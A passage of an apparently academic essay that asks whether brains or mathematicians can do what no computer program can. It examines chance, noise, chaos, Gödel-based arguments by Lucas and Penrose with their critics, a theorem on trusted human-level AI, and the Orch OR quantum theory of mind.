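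Chance is a separate difficulty, and one reason the bold thesis is easy to refute. Suppose we watch a radioactive sample and write 1 for each second in which an atom decays and 0 for each second in which none does. If the decays are truly random and the list goes on forever, the probability that any Turing machine would produce exactly that list is zero, because there are infinitely more endless lists than programs.

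A random list doesn't undermine the computability premise, because we can't use it to answer any question we might have. Tossing fair coins can save a machine time, but it doesn't let the machine compute any new functions. Suppose a coin-tossing machine answers every question in some range correctly more than half the time. An ordinary program can go through the possible sequences of tosses, shortest first, and add up the probability of each answer until one answer's total passes a half, and that answer is the correct one.

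A simulated brain could also use random numbers wherever chance affects the real one, as in Turing's digital imitation of the differential analyser.

### Continuous quantities and noise

Continuity looks like a more serious problem than chance, because a single exact quantity can hold an unlimited amount of information. If all programs are listed in order, there is a number between 0 and 1 whose *n*th binary digit after the point is 1 when the *n*th program halts and 0 when it does not. This number contains the solution to the halting problem, so anyone with a rod of exactly that length and a perfect ruler could read off the answers.

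Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed in the 1990s that neural networks could in theory use such numbers. A network's behaviour depends on its weights, which are the strengths of the connections between its units. If the weights can be any exact real numbers, then for any function from strings of 0s and 1s to other such strings, some network can compute it, even if no Turing machine can.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises two objections to treating these networks as real possibilities. Whoever built one would need to set the weights to non-computable values, and so would already need a hypercomputer. The weights would also need unlimited precision. Answering the question about the 100th program would require a weight accurate to about one part in 10<sup>30</sup>. If random disturbances change the weight by one part in a thousand, only about the first ten answers can be recovered.

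Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved in 1998 that, in their model, any noise in the continuous quantities, however small, reduces such a network to the power of a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no tape. A finite automaton is less powerful than a Turing machine and cannot, for example, check whether the brackets balance in formulas of every length.

Brains are noisy, and the strength of a connection between two neurons doesn't stay fixed to thirty decimal places. This seems to me the best physical reason to think that continuity does not put scientific skill beyond computers. It doesn't make the simulation practical, though, because a finite automaton can still have too many states for any computer to handle.

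In 1981, Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards found a subtler exception in the three-dimensional wave equation, which physicists routinely use to describe such things as how sound spreads through air. They described a wave with a computable initial shape that later takes a value no Turing machine can approximate to arbitrary accuracy. Waves from all over a sphere arrive at its centre together, and this focusing can magnify fine wrinkles in the initial shape. With suitable wrinkles at every scale, the value at the centre is non-computable.

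According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody knows whether such initial conditions are physically possible. They look unlikely in a brain. Air and tissue consist of molecules, so a pressure wave cannot have detail much finer than the gaps between them, and noise blurs even much coarser detail. The non-computable value also matters only if we need unlimited accuracy. The computability premise requires only a fixed accuracy, and some fraction will always be close enough to the value for that.

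### Physics with undecidable questions

A question is undecidable if no program answers every case of it correctly, as with the halting problem. In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf proved that it is undecidable whether a material has a gap between its lowest possible energy and the next lowest. This gap affects many of the material's properties. They built the halting problem into the interactions between particles, so that a general method for finding gaps would also solve the halting problem. Cubitt and his colleagues admit that their model materials are rather artificial. The proof also concerns materials of unlimited size, and brains are finite.

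The physicists Mir Faizal, Lawrence Krauss, Arshid Shabir and Francesco Marino drew a much larger conclusion in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025). They treat a final theory of physics as a set of axioms from which space, time and everything else would be calculated. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent set of axioms of a certain kind that is rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements about numbers neither proved nor refuted. They infer that no calculation could capture all the facts of physics, and conclude that a complete account of nature needs "non-algorithmic understanding" and that the universe cannot be a computer simulation.

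This argument has a problem because a computer can simulate a system perfectly without being able to answer every question about it. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells, each either alive or dead, and at every step a cell's next state depends on how many of its neighbours are alive. A few lines of code can run the game exactly. But some patterns of cells can act as Turing machines, so no program can determine, for every starting pattern, whether all the cells will eventually die.

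Copeland's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry had already distinguished the thesis that a Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system from a stronger "Total thesis", that a Turing machine can also calculate every physical aspect of a system's behaviour. Undecidable questions threaten the Total thesis but can leave the simulation thesis true. To refute the simulation thesis, Faizal and his colleagues would have to show that some physical process does something at a definite time that no program can approximate. An incomplete set of axioms is not a process of this kind. Even if such a process existed in the physics of the very early universe, it would matter to the computability premise only if it affected how neurons work.

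### Chaos and the analogue brain

A more practical objection is that brains are analogue and computers are digital, and that this difference might matter even if both obey computable laws. Highfield revived this objection in September 2026 in *Digital machines can't even simulate simple chaos faithfully*. He mainly argues against the idea that a digital computer could be conscious, but he also warns against assuming that digital computation can reproduce everything a brain does.

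His evidence comes from chaotic systems, in which tiny differences quickly grow into large ones. In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a weather simulation with slightly rounded numbers, and it produced completely different weather. Highfield argues that digital computers can go wrong in a worse way. He describes a study by Bruce Boghosian, Peter Coveney and Hongyan Wang of a simple chaotic rule: take a number between 0 and 1, multiply it by a constant greater than 1, keep only the part after the decimal point, and repeat. When the constant is an even whole number, standard computer arithmetic can produce entirely the wrong kind of behaviour, and using more digits does not fix this. With most other constants, the results look plausible but can still contain significant errors.

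The case where the constant is 2 is easy to work by hand. Mathematicians call it the doubling map and write it *x* → 2*x* mod 1, where "mod 1" means dropping the whole-number part. In binary, doubling moves every digit one place to the left, and "mod 1" then deletes whatever has crossed the point. Starting from 11/16, which is 0.1011 in binary, the values are:

| Step | Binary | Fraction |
|---|---|---|
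| 0 | 0.1011 | 11/16 |
| 1 | 0.011 | 3/8 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

Each step removes one binary digit, so any number with finitely many binary digits eventually reaches 0 and stays there. Standard computer arithmetic can store only such numbers. In the common 32-bit format, a number between 1/2 and 1 has at most 24 binary digits after the point, so it reaches 0 within 24 steps. In the 64-bit format it takes at most 53 steps, and with a thousand digits it would take at most a thousand.

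The true behaviour is different. Almost every number between 0 and 1 has binary digits that go on for ever without a pattern. From such a starting number, the values never settle down, and in the long run half of them fall below 1/2 and half above. The computer doubles each value exactly, so the error comes entirely from cutting off the digits of the starting number.

Highfield is right that adding digits does not help if their number is fixed, but that limit comes from a storage format and does not apply to Turing machines. A program can store 1/3 as a pair of whole numbers and correctly produce 1/3, 2/3, 1/3, 2/3 indefinitely. It can also start from the fractional part of π and calculate new digits as the map uses up the old ones. To find the value after 1,000 steps to 20 binary places, it needs the first 1,020 binary digits of the starting number. The doubling map is therefore computable,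 and following it exactly requires one extra digit per step.

This remedy doesn't work for a real brain, because nobody can measure its starting state to a thousand digits. If a brain is chaotic, a simulation of it will soon diverge from the original, but so would a second biological brain whose starting state differed from the first by less than any instrument could detect. The divergence therefore gives no reason to think that computers in particular are unsuited to the work.

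### Matching an ability without matching a history

Simon (2024) replies to a similar argument in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*. He grants, for the sake of discussion, that chaos rules out copying a particular brain so closely that the copy makes every choice the original would make. But he denies that it rules out producing a system with human-level intelligence, which need not match any particular person. Similarly, meteorologists can't predict which houses a hurricane will hit, but they can simulate a hurricane that behaves as hurricanes typically do.

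He compares this with an early drum machine, the SP-1200, whose timing was too coarse to capture the fine rhythms of a human drummer. Musicians still made music with it. He also points out that a slightly stronger link between two units in an artificial neural network can change a few decisions and lead to very different behaviour later. An artificial network is a program, so sensitivity to small differences does not show that a system is non-computational.

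This reply works well against arguments that rest only on the brain's unpredictability. Scientific skill evidently survives the small disturbances that every brain undergoes, so most of the paths a chaotic brain could take must share it. A program can therefore have the skill without following any particular path.

However, a simulation of the doubling map that gets stuck at 0 reproduces neither the particular history nor the map's typical behaviour. One remedy is to add a randomly chosen digit at the right-hand end after each step. The values then never settle at 0 for good, and they spend the right share of their time in each part of the range. This simulation soon loses track of the original sequence, but it is a good model of what the map typically does. In an analogue device, noise supplies the extra digits.

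We can check that remedy because mathematicians have proved what the doubling map does in the long run. Nobody has a comparable theorem about brains, so a modeller could leave out something important without noticing it from the equations. Simon accepts that his reply does not show that a computer can reproduce whatever makes people intelligent. It shows only that chaos does not prove that a computer cannot.

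Researchers could at least test the model's scientific skill by giving it scientific problems and judging its work. The test would have to be long, because important discoveries are rare even in the careers of excellent scientists, and a simulation could get a brain's everyday behaviour right while producing good ideas much less often than the original.

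## Does Gödel's theorem show that mathematicians exceed any program?

The best-known attempt to prove the computability premise false comes from logic and does not depend on how brains work. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent system of rules for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that mathematicians can still see that these statements are true, so no program can match a mathematician. Most logicians who have studied the argument think it fails, although they still disagree about where its latest version goes wrong.

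### Formal systems and what they leave out

A formal system consists of a precise language, a set of axioms and rules for deriving statements from other statements. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. A computer can check every step, so it can list everything the system proves by working through all possible proofs in order of length. Conversely, for any program that prints statements of arithmetic, there is a formal system that proves those statements and their logical consequences. Results about formal systems are therefore also results about programs.

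The standard example is Peano arithmetic, or PA. Its language has symbols for zero, "the next number", addition, multiplication and "less than or equal to", and logical words such as "not" and "every". Some axioms express simple facts, such as that zero does not come after any number. The others express mathematical induction, the principle that if zero has a property, and whenever a number has it the next number does too, then every number has it.

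A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Consistency is essential because, in ordinary logic, every statement follows from a contradiction. A system is sound if everything it proves is true. Every sound system is consistent, but a consistent system can still prove falsehoods.

Gödel assigned numbers to statements and proofs, so that claims about what PA can prove became claims about whole numbers. He then constructed a statement G that is true exactly when PA cannot prove G.

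1. Suppose PA proves G. Then a proof of G exists, and PA can confirm this by calculation.
2. PA therefore also proves that G has a proof, which amounts to proving "not G". So PA is inconsistent.
3. It follows that if PA is consistent, it has no proof of G, and G is true.

According to the first incompleteness theorem, if PA is consistent, some statement of arithmetic is neither provable nor refutable in PA. Gödel's proof that PA cannot refute G needed a slightly stronger assumption than consistency. J. Barkley Rosser later proved the theorem assuming only consistency, by using a different statement.

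The second incompleteness theorem is that PA, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency. PA's consistency can be written in arithmetic as the statement that no number encodes a PA proof of 0 = 1. The three steps above can be carried out inside PA, so PA proves "if PA is consistent, then G". If PA also proved its own consistency, it would prove G, which a consistent PA cannot do.

Both theorems hold for every consistent formal system that contains a modest amount of arithmetic. But a stronger system can often prove what a weaker one cannot. The usual axioms of set theory, called ZFC, prove that PA is consistent, so a program that lists the theorems of ZFC will eventually print this fact. A mathematician who sees that PA is consistent has therefore not done anything that a program cannot do. If ZFC is consistent, the same program will never print that ZFC is consistent, but a program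 for a still stronger system will.

### Gödel's either/or

Gödel himself drew a cautious conclusion about minds in a lecture of 1951. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, restates it using three collections of statements. F contains whatever a particular formal system proves, K contains whatever an idealised human mathematician could prove given unlimited time and memory, and T contains all the truths. Everyone in the debate assumes that K contains only truths. The argument then goes as follows:

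1. Suppose that some formal system F proves exactly the statements in K.
2. Then F proves only truths, so it is consistent.
3. By the second incompleteness theorem, F does not prove its own consistency, although this is true.
4. Since F and K are the same, no human mathematician could ever prove it either.
5. So either no formal system matches the idealised mathematician, or some truths of arithmetic are for ever beyond human proof.

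Gödel believed that the human mind surpasses every machine and that no mathematical truth is beyond it. But he claimed to have proved only that either the mind surpasses every machine or some mathematical truths are beyond it, and both could be true. He allowed that a machine might be equivalent to human mathematical intuition. In that case, people could never know with mathematical certainty that everything the machine produced was correct, and they would mistake not knowing how their own minds work for having inexhaustible powers.

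Gödel thought that anyone who sees with certainty that all the axioms and rules of a formal system F are correct must also see that F is consistent, and so knows something F cannot prove. This is right, but it applies only to systems that someone can see are correct.

### Lucas against the machine

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, claimed to prove that the mind is not a machine. He described the dispute as a game in which a defender of mechanism proposes a particular machine as a model of the mind, and Lucas finds the Gödel statement of the corresponding formal system. The machine cannot prove this statement, but Lucas can see that it is true. If the defender adds the statement to the machine's axioms, the result is a new machine with its own Gödel statement.

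Lucas's opponent might instead give the machine a rule that automatically adds Gödel statements without end. Lucas replied that a machine with this rule is still a definite machine, so it too has a Gödel statement. Turing had already objected in 1950 that a person can beat only one machine at a time this way, not all machines at once. Lucas considered this irrelevant, because he held that a model of the mind has to be a particular machine.

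The weak point in Lucas's argument is his claim to see that the Gödel statement is true. A mathematician can prove that *if* a system is consistent, its Gödel statement is true, but the system can prove this too. To conclude that the statement is true, the mathematician has to know that the system is consistent. Hilary Putnam made this criticism in 1960 of an earlier version of the argument by Ernest Nagel and James Newman. Paul Benacerraf added in 1967 that Lucas had not ruled out that a person might be a Turing machine but be unable to find out which one.

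Putnam had suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines. Lucas replied that people's contradictions are mistakes, like a machine's occasional malfunctions, and that people withdraw them when they notice, whereas an inconsistent system could prove any statement. He also thought people could reasonably assert their own consistency on informal grounds, because they have to assume it to think at all.

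This is a fair reply to the suggestion that people are inconsistent, but it does not help Lucas win his game. Even if he knows that he is consistent, he still has to recognise that the system he is given is consistent, without being told that it describes his own mind.

Koellner uses the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture, to show how hard it can be to tell whether a system is consistent. Suppose we add the hypothesis to Peano arithmetic (PA) as an axiom. If the hypothesis is false, a finite calculation can show this, so PA disproves it and the new system is inconsistent. If the hypothesis is true, the new system is consistent. Anyone who could tell whether this system was consistent would therefore know whether the Riemann hypothesis was true.

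Lucas could answer that an idealised mathematician with unlimited time could tell whether a system is consistent. But the argument works only if this mathematician can recognise every consistent system as consistent. That ability would solve the halting problem, since a system is consistent exactly when a program searching it for contradictions never halts. Assuming that mathematicians have this ability therefore means assuming that they surpass every program, which is what Lucas set out to prove.

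### Systems that experts could not judge

Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from what he took to be laws of logic. In 1902, when the second volume of his work was at the printer's, Bertrand Russell wrote to him about a contradiction in it. Frege's axioms implied that there is a set of all the sets that are not members of themselves. That set is a member of itself if and only if it is not. Frege was as well placed as anyone to judge whether his system was consistent, and he had wrongly believed that it was.

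Lucas mentions that everyday ideas about sets turned out to be inconsistent, and he replies that mathematicians would reject any faulty system and build a better one, as they did after Russell's discovery. But repairing a system once somebody finds a contradiction is different from seeing in advance that there is none.

In 1937 the philosopher W. V. Quine proposed a set theory called New Foundations. Its axioms fit in a few lines, yet for more than seventy years nobody could find a contradiction in it or give a generally accepted proof that it had none. Randall Holmes eventually produced a consistency proof so intricate that other mathematicians struggled to check it. Sky Wilshaw translated the proof into the language of Lean, a program that checks proofs, and Lean verified it in 2024.

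A formal system that captured everything a mathematician can prove might be as complicated as her brain. Specialists needed most of a century to judge whether a system that fits on a postcard was consistent, so there is little reason to think that anyone could recognise the consistency of the mathematician's system by inspection.

### Could a mathematician be a machine without knowing which?

Koellner also asks whether a better argument might succeed where Lucas's failed. He uses a formal theory called EAT, which combines PA with axioms about truth and about what the idealised mathematician can prove. These axioms strongly favour Lucas's side. They make the mathematician infallible, aware of everything she knows, and able to draw every logical consequence of it, so she knows even logical truths with more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe.

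Gödel's either/or is provable in EAT, as the logician William Reinhardt showed. Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson also worked out how EAT bears on three claims about machines:

| Claim | Status in EAT |
|---|---|
| Some Turing machine proves exactly what the mathematician can prove. | Consistent with the axioms (Reinhardt) |
| The mathematician knows that some Turing machine does so. | Consistent with the axioms (Carlson) |
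| There is a particular Turing machine that the mathematician knows does so. | Contradicts the axioms (Reinhardt) |

The difference between the last two claims is like the difference between knowing that someone in a crowd is the tallest and knowing who it is. Koellner suspects that Lucas and Penrose had a good argument that we can't know *which* machine we are, and mistook it for an argument that we aren't machines.

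These results show that nobody can use the assumptions in EAT to refute the idea that mathematicians are machines, but they do not show that the idea is true. Koellner thinks these assumptions cover everything Lucas and the early Penrose explicitly relied on. He doubts that talk of an idealised human mind makes good sense, and grants it only for the sake of argument.

### Penrose's attempts to close the gap

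In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), Penrose tried to rule out the possibility that mathematicians follow a sound procedure too complicated for them to understand. He argued that mathematicians do not accept results on the authority of obscure rules, since they expect every proof to reduce to simple and obvious steps. Published proofs do reduce this way, but the brain process that finds and checks a proof could be extremely complicated even when each line of the proof is obvious.

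In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose concluded, more carefully, that mathematicians are not using "a knowably sound algorithm". Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, accepts this but points out that they could still be using a sound algorithm that no one can know is sound. Penrose argued against this possibility too. He said that if a system F captures our reasoning, it consists of axioms and rules. We would see that the axioms were true and the rules valid, because we would not rely on rules we found fundamentally dubious. We would therefore see that F was sound.

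Chalmers replies that F might simulate a whole brain, taking in a statement and eventually outputting "yes" or "no". Logicians can convert any such program into axioms and rules, but the rules may be about as complicated as the program, and nobody would find them obviously valid. A mathematician also could not discover by introspection that F was the system she embodied. She might discover it by studying her brain, but then she would be using information that was not part of F, and Gödel's theorem does not prevent her from learning in this way that F is consistent.

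In *Penrose's Gödelian argument*, the logician Solomon Feferman (1995) makes a different criticism, listing many technical errors in the book. For example, Penrose claimed that adding a consistent system's Gödel statement to its axioms always gives another consistent system. Feferman's counterexample is PA with the extra axiom "PA is inconsistent". If PA is consistent, so is this system, because PA cannot refute the extra axiom. But adding the statement that this system is consistent makes it inconsistent, because that statement implies that PA is consistent, which contradicts the extra axiom.

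The example also shows that a player in Lucas's game who keeps adding Gödel statements to a system has to know more than that the system is consistent. Feferman did not think the errors undermined Penrose's case by themselves. He considered a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but wrote that Penrose's argument did nothing to strengthen this view. Penrose (1996) accepted the technical corrections and replied that his main arguments did not depend on the mistakes.

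### Supposing that "I am F"

Penrose complained that almost all his critics had overlooked the book's central new argument. This one does not require a mathematician to recognise F as sound by examining it. She only supposes that she is F, meaning that F captures every method of mathematical proof available to humans, and reasons from there:

1. Suppose that I am F.
2. My methods of proof are sound, so F is sound.
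3. Let F′ be F with the added assumption "I am F". On my supposition this assumption is true, so F′ is sound too.
4. The Gödel statement of F′ is therefore true, and F′ cannot prove it.
5. But I have just derived it from the supposition that I am F, and F′ is supposed to capture everything I can derive in this way.
6. This is a contradiction, so I am not F. The same reasoning applies to any other system.

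Chalmers took this argument much more seriously than he took earlier ones. In his version, the mathematician supposes that she *knows* she is F, so the conclusion would be only that nobody can know which system they are. Penrose answered that she need only suppose that she is F, which would rule out her being F at all.

Chalmers placed the problem in step 2, where the mathematician relies on knowing that her own methods are sound. Using an idea from Daryl McCullough, he argued that this leads to a contradiction even without any assumption about machines. A reasoner who can do arithmetic, is aware of her own beliefs and is certain that they are consistent can construct a statement S that is true exactly when she does not believe S. She reasons that if she believed S, she would also believe that she did not believe it, and her beliefs would be inconsistent. Since she is certain they are consistent,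 she concludes that she does not believe S. But that makes S true, so she now believes S, and her beliefs are inconsistent. If certainty about one's own soundness is enough to produce a contradiction, Penrose cannot attribute the contradiction to the assumption that the mathematician is F.

Penrose replied that self-trust is harmless if it covers only a restricted class of statements. He limited his argument to statements that a particular Turing machine never halts. An imaginary oracle that judged all such statements correctly and asserted nothing else could safely trust itself. Chalmers's statement S is about beliefs, so it falls outside this class.

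This is a good answer to Chalmers, but the restriction does not remove all the sources of paradox from the argument. "I am F" is not a statement that some machine never halts. Since F′ includes whatever follows from "I am F", F has to capture the mathematician's reasoning about her own knowledge as well as about numbers. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, finds that the argument needs notions of truth and provability that can apply to statements containing those same notions. Such notions produce paradoxes like "this statement is false" unless logicians restrict them.

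In *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*, Shapiro concludes that the premises are inconsistent if these notions are unrestricted, and that the usual restrictions tend to invalidate Penrose's reasoning. Koellner used a system called DTK, in which paradoxical statements are indeterminate (neither true nor false). Gödel's either/or is also provable in DTK, but Koellner objects that Penrose's argument twice applies rules about truth and provability to indeterminate statements, for which those rules are not valid.

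Corradini and Galvan (2022), in *Analysis of Penrose's Second Argument Formalised in DTK System*, reply that a suitable interpretation makes both steps legitimate, but still find the argument partly inconclusive. *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox* (2018) constructs a theory in which Penrose's strategy works, then rejects the result as implausible because it depends on a pathological feature of that theory.

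Even a successful argument might prove less than Penrose wanted. According to *A Note on Gödel's First Disjunct Formalised in DTK System*, the formal version shows, under certain conditions, that what a system proves must differ from what people can know. The difference could be that the system proves things people cannot, and such a program would not be evidence that mathematicians will stay ahead of AI.

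### If the argument were sound

Even if Lucas and Penrose were right that no single program could prove everything an idealised mathematician can, working mathematicians would still mostly publish theorems that are provable in ZFC or another known system. An exhaustive search would eventually find those proofs, however slowly. Incompleteness concerns statements that have no proof in a system, so it does not explain why some existing proofs are hard to find or who is better at finding them.

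The statements that Lucas used against machines are also unusual. He conceded that they were "niggling, even trivial", and he expected that engineers would one day be able to simulate any particular piece of mental behaviour, though never all of them in one machine. If a mathematician noticed that the system her AI used was consistent, she could add this as an axiom. The AI could then prove the original system's Gödel statement, although the expanded system would have a new one that it could not prove.

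Mathematicians believe that ZFC is consistent partly because about a century of heavy use has produced no contradiction. This is inductive evidence, which a program can weigh without a formal proof. Lucas considered machines that provisionally adopt unproved statements and drop them if they lead to contradictions. He argued that the statements such a machine could accept by definite rules would still form a system with a Gödel statement. But this argument again requires someone to know that the system is sound.

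Non-computational insight might matter more when mathematicians choose new axioms. ZFC neither proves nor refutes the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, and set theorists have argued for decades about which further axioms would settle it. Perhaps some future mathematician will see the right answer by a process that no program can follow. But set theorists have not agreed on an answer, so the continuum hypothesis is not yet an example of human success.

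The argument hardly applies outside mathematics. Koellner restricts the question to mathematical outputs and sets aside creativity and other abilities. A biologist's conclusions from an experiment are not theorems, and neither Gödel's theorems nor Lucas's argument gives any reason to think her choice of experiment is non-computational.

### A theorem about trusted AI

A recent theorem uses Gödel's and Turing's methods to reach a conclusion that sounds close to Lucas's. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and human-level all at once. They define these terms strictly:

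- **Accurate:** the system never gives a wrong answer, although it may answer "don't know".
- **Trusted:** some group of people assume that the system is accurate.
- **Human-level:** whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving it too.

Their main example is the task of judging whether a program is well-behaved, meaning that it always halts. In the simplest case, the AI system, A, always gives a definite response in a finite time. The proof adapts the one for the halting problem. It uses a program, P, that runs for ever if A classifies P as well-behaved and halts at once otherwise.

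If A reported that P is well-behaved, A would be wrong. An accurate A therefore never reports this, and P halts. People who trust A can follow this reasoning and conclude that P is well-behaved, which A cannot correctly report. They can therefore solve a problem that A cannot, so A is not human-level as defined.

Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to halting within a time limit. For any limit, they construct a program for which people who trust A can give a short proof that it will not halt in time, while A needs almost the whole limit to give the same answer. They also relax the requirement of perfect accuracy. Suppose that A always finishes and that the probability of its giving any particular answer is either zero or within 0.25 of the probability that the answer is true. Then some program provably halts with probability at least 0.99, but A always abstains on it.

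The theorem is correct under these definitions, but the definition of "human-level" is extremely demanding. A system that outperformed every scientist on every problem of scientific interest would not qualify, because of a single program designed to contradict it. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their results concern the worst case and that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

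The people in the proof also have the advantage of assuming that A is accurate. If it is not, their conclusion that P halts may be wrong, just as a proof of PA's Gödel statement is worthless if PA is inconsistent. A second AI system could make the same assumption and reach the same conclusion, so this advantage is not specific to humans. Panigrahy and Sharan state that, unlike Lucas and Penrose, they are not trying to separate human reasoning from AI in general.

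The same argument applies to a human expert. A program could wait an hour for Alice to predict whether it will halt, then run forever if she has said it will halt, and halt otherwise. If Alice never makes mistakes, she won't say that it will halt, so it will. Colleagues who trust her can say this at once, but she can't say it within the hour without being wrong.

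## Do quantum processes in neurons put minds beyond computers?

If mathematicians can do something that no program can, as Penrose infers from Gödel's theorem, their brains must contain a physical process that no program can simulate. Penrose looked for this process in the connection between quantum mechanics and gravity, which nobody has fully worked out. In the mid-1990s he and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff published a theory called orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR. Hameroff recalls in *orch or* that Penrose's idea needed a quantum computer in the brain, and that microtubules seemed to fit perfectly.

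Microtubules are hollow protein tubes about 25 nanometres (billionths of a metre) wide. They give cells their shape and act as tracks along which other proteins carry cargo. Each consists of many copies of a protein called tubulin, and a neuron contains about a billion tubulins.

### How the theory works

A quantum object can be in a superposition, a combination of states such as being in one place and being in another. Anyone who measures its position finds it in only one place, and quantum mechanics gives the probability of each result. Physicists call the change from a superposition to a single result "collapse", and they disagree about whether it is a real event.

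Penrose thinks that it is real and that gravity causes it. Mass curves space and time, so an object in two places would curve them in two different ways at once. He argues that such a combination is unstable and lasts for about

*t* = ħ/*E*<sub>G</sub>

where ħ is a constant of quantum mechanics, about 1.05 × 10<sup>−34</sup> joule-seconds. *E*<sub>G</sub> measures, in gravitational terms, how much the two arrangements of mass differ. Heavier objects and wider separations generally give a larger *E*<sub>G</sub> and a faster collapse. The physicist Lajos Diósi independently proposed much the same formula.

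In Hameroff and Penrose (2014), in *Consciousness in the universe*, the theory has roughly these steps:

1. Tubulins in many neurons enter a shared superposition and carry out a quantum computation.
2. The superposition collapses by itself after the time given by Penrose's formula.
3. The collapse is a moment of conscious awareness or choice, and its result influences which neurons fire.
4. Something in this process is non-computable, which is how people can understand what no program can.

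Electrical rhythms of about 40 cycles per second often accompany consciousness, so Hameroff and Penrose used a collapse time of 1/40 of a second. Dividing ħ by this time gives an *E*<sub>G</sub> of about 4 × 10<sup>−33</sup> joules, a trillionth of the typical heat energy of one molecule in a warm brain. Hameroff and Penrose calculated that a superposition with this *E*<sub>G</sub> would involve about 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> tubulins in about 20,000 neurons (McQueen, 2023, *Have underground radiation measurements refuted the Orch OR theory?*). That is about one in every thousand tubulins in each neuron.

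Orch OR therefore combines three claims that need separate evidence:

- Superpositions of many molecules occur in neurons and last long enough to matter.
- They influence thought.
- What they do is non-computable.

Ordinary quantum mechanics could support only the first two claims, because a classical computer can simulate any quantum computer, however slowly. *Nontrivial quantum effects in biology* (2007), a sceptical account by physicists, points out that Penrose and Hameroff need a new theory of nature for the third. Randomness alone does not make a process non-computable, although *Understanding Physical Processes in Describing a State of Consciousness* (2023) explains "non-computability" in Orch OR as meaning "non-deterministic".

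### Can a superposition survive in a warm brain?

When a molecule bounces off a particle that is in a superposition of two places, the molecule's path afterwards depends on the particle's position. The surroundings then contain a record of that position, and the superposition no longer has any observable quantum effects. This process is called decoherence, and engineers cool and isolate many quantum computers to slow it down.

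Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, estimated that decoherence would destroy a neuron's superposition of firing and not firing in about 10<sup>−20</sup> seconds. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane, so a neuron in this superposition would have about a million ions on both sides of the membrane at once. A collision with any one of them would reveal which side it was on, and this would end the superposition.

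For microtubules, he considered a disturbance in electric charge that travels along the tube, which supporters of quantum theories had proposed carries information. He ignored collisions with water and counted only the electric influence of the nearest ion outside the tube. Even so, a superposition of this disturbance in two well-separated places would last only 10<sup>−13</sup> seconds. Orch OR needs 25 milliseconds, which is 250 billion times longer.

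Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszynski replied in 2002 that Tegmark had calculated the wrong superposition. Khan, Huang and colleagues summarise the dispute from the theory's side in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats* (2024). Tegmark had assumed separations of tens of nanometres, but in Orch OR the two positions are femtometres apart, about the size of an atomic nucleus. In Tegmark's formula, a separation ten million times smaller makes the superposition last ten million times longer, which raises his result to about 10<sup>−6</sup> seconds. Hagan and his colleagues also disputed other assumptions and calculated 10<sup>−5</sup> to 10<sup>−4</sup> seconds.

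The objection about separation is reasonable, but even 10<sup>−4</sup> seconds is 250 times too short for a collapse that takes 25 milliseconds. McQueen notes that Hameroff and Penrose have since replaced that figure with a range of collapse times. A shorter collapse time makes decoherence less of a problem but requires a larger *E*<sub>G</sub>. For a collapse within 10<sup>−4</sup> seconds, *E*<sub>G</sub> must be 250 times larger, which by the same method means about 5 × 10<sup>12</sup> tubulins. Larger superpositions usually decohere faster, which creates a new difficulty. *Quantum Models of Mind* also argues that the criticism of Tegmark contains a mistake about temperature.

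Tegmark also argued more generally that even if some part of the brain stayed coherent for a long time, it would decohere as soon as it communicated with neurons. This is a bigger problem for the idea that consciousness itself is a quantum state than for the idea that quantum processes help people think. A quantum computer also loses its superposition when it passes its answer to ordinary electronics, but the answer is still useful.

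### Looking for collapse underground

Physicists have tested one version of gravitational collapse without using brains. Penrose's formula describes when a collapse happens but not how. Diósi supplied equations in which collapses occur at random and constantly jostle every particle. Charged particles emit radiation when jostled, so all matter should glow very faintly.

*Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse* (Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues, 2021) reports a search for this glow under the Gran Sasso mountains in Italy, where rock blocks most cosmic rays. A shielded germanium detector ran for about 62 days and recorded 576 events in the relevant energy range, compared with 506 expected from known radioactivity.

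The predicted glow depends on *R*<sub>0</sub>, the distance over which each particle's mass is spread out. Penrose had suggested setting *R*<sub>0</sub> to the spread of the nucleus's position, which in cold germanium is about 5 × 10<sup>−12</sup> metres. By the experimenters' formula, this value would have produced about 144,000 extra events. They concluded that *R*<sub>0</sub> must be at least 5.4 × 10<sup>−11</sup> metres, so Diósi's equations cannot be right with Penrose's value.

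This is a problem for a version of Orch OR that uses Diósi's equations. A larger *R*<sub>0</sub> means slower collapse, so more tubulins must take part to keep the time at 25 milliseconds. McQueen reports that Derakhshani and colleagues calculated in 2022 that this would take 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> tubulins in 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> neurons, about four million times as many neurons as a brain has. He accepts the result, but points out that nobody had advocated this version. Penrose instead proposes that a collapse acts backwards in time, so the particle was always in roughly one place and never receives a jolt that would make it radiate. He has not given this idea an exact mathematical form.

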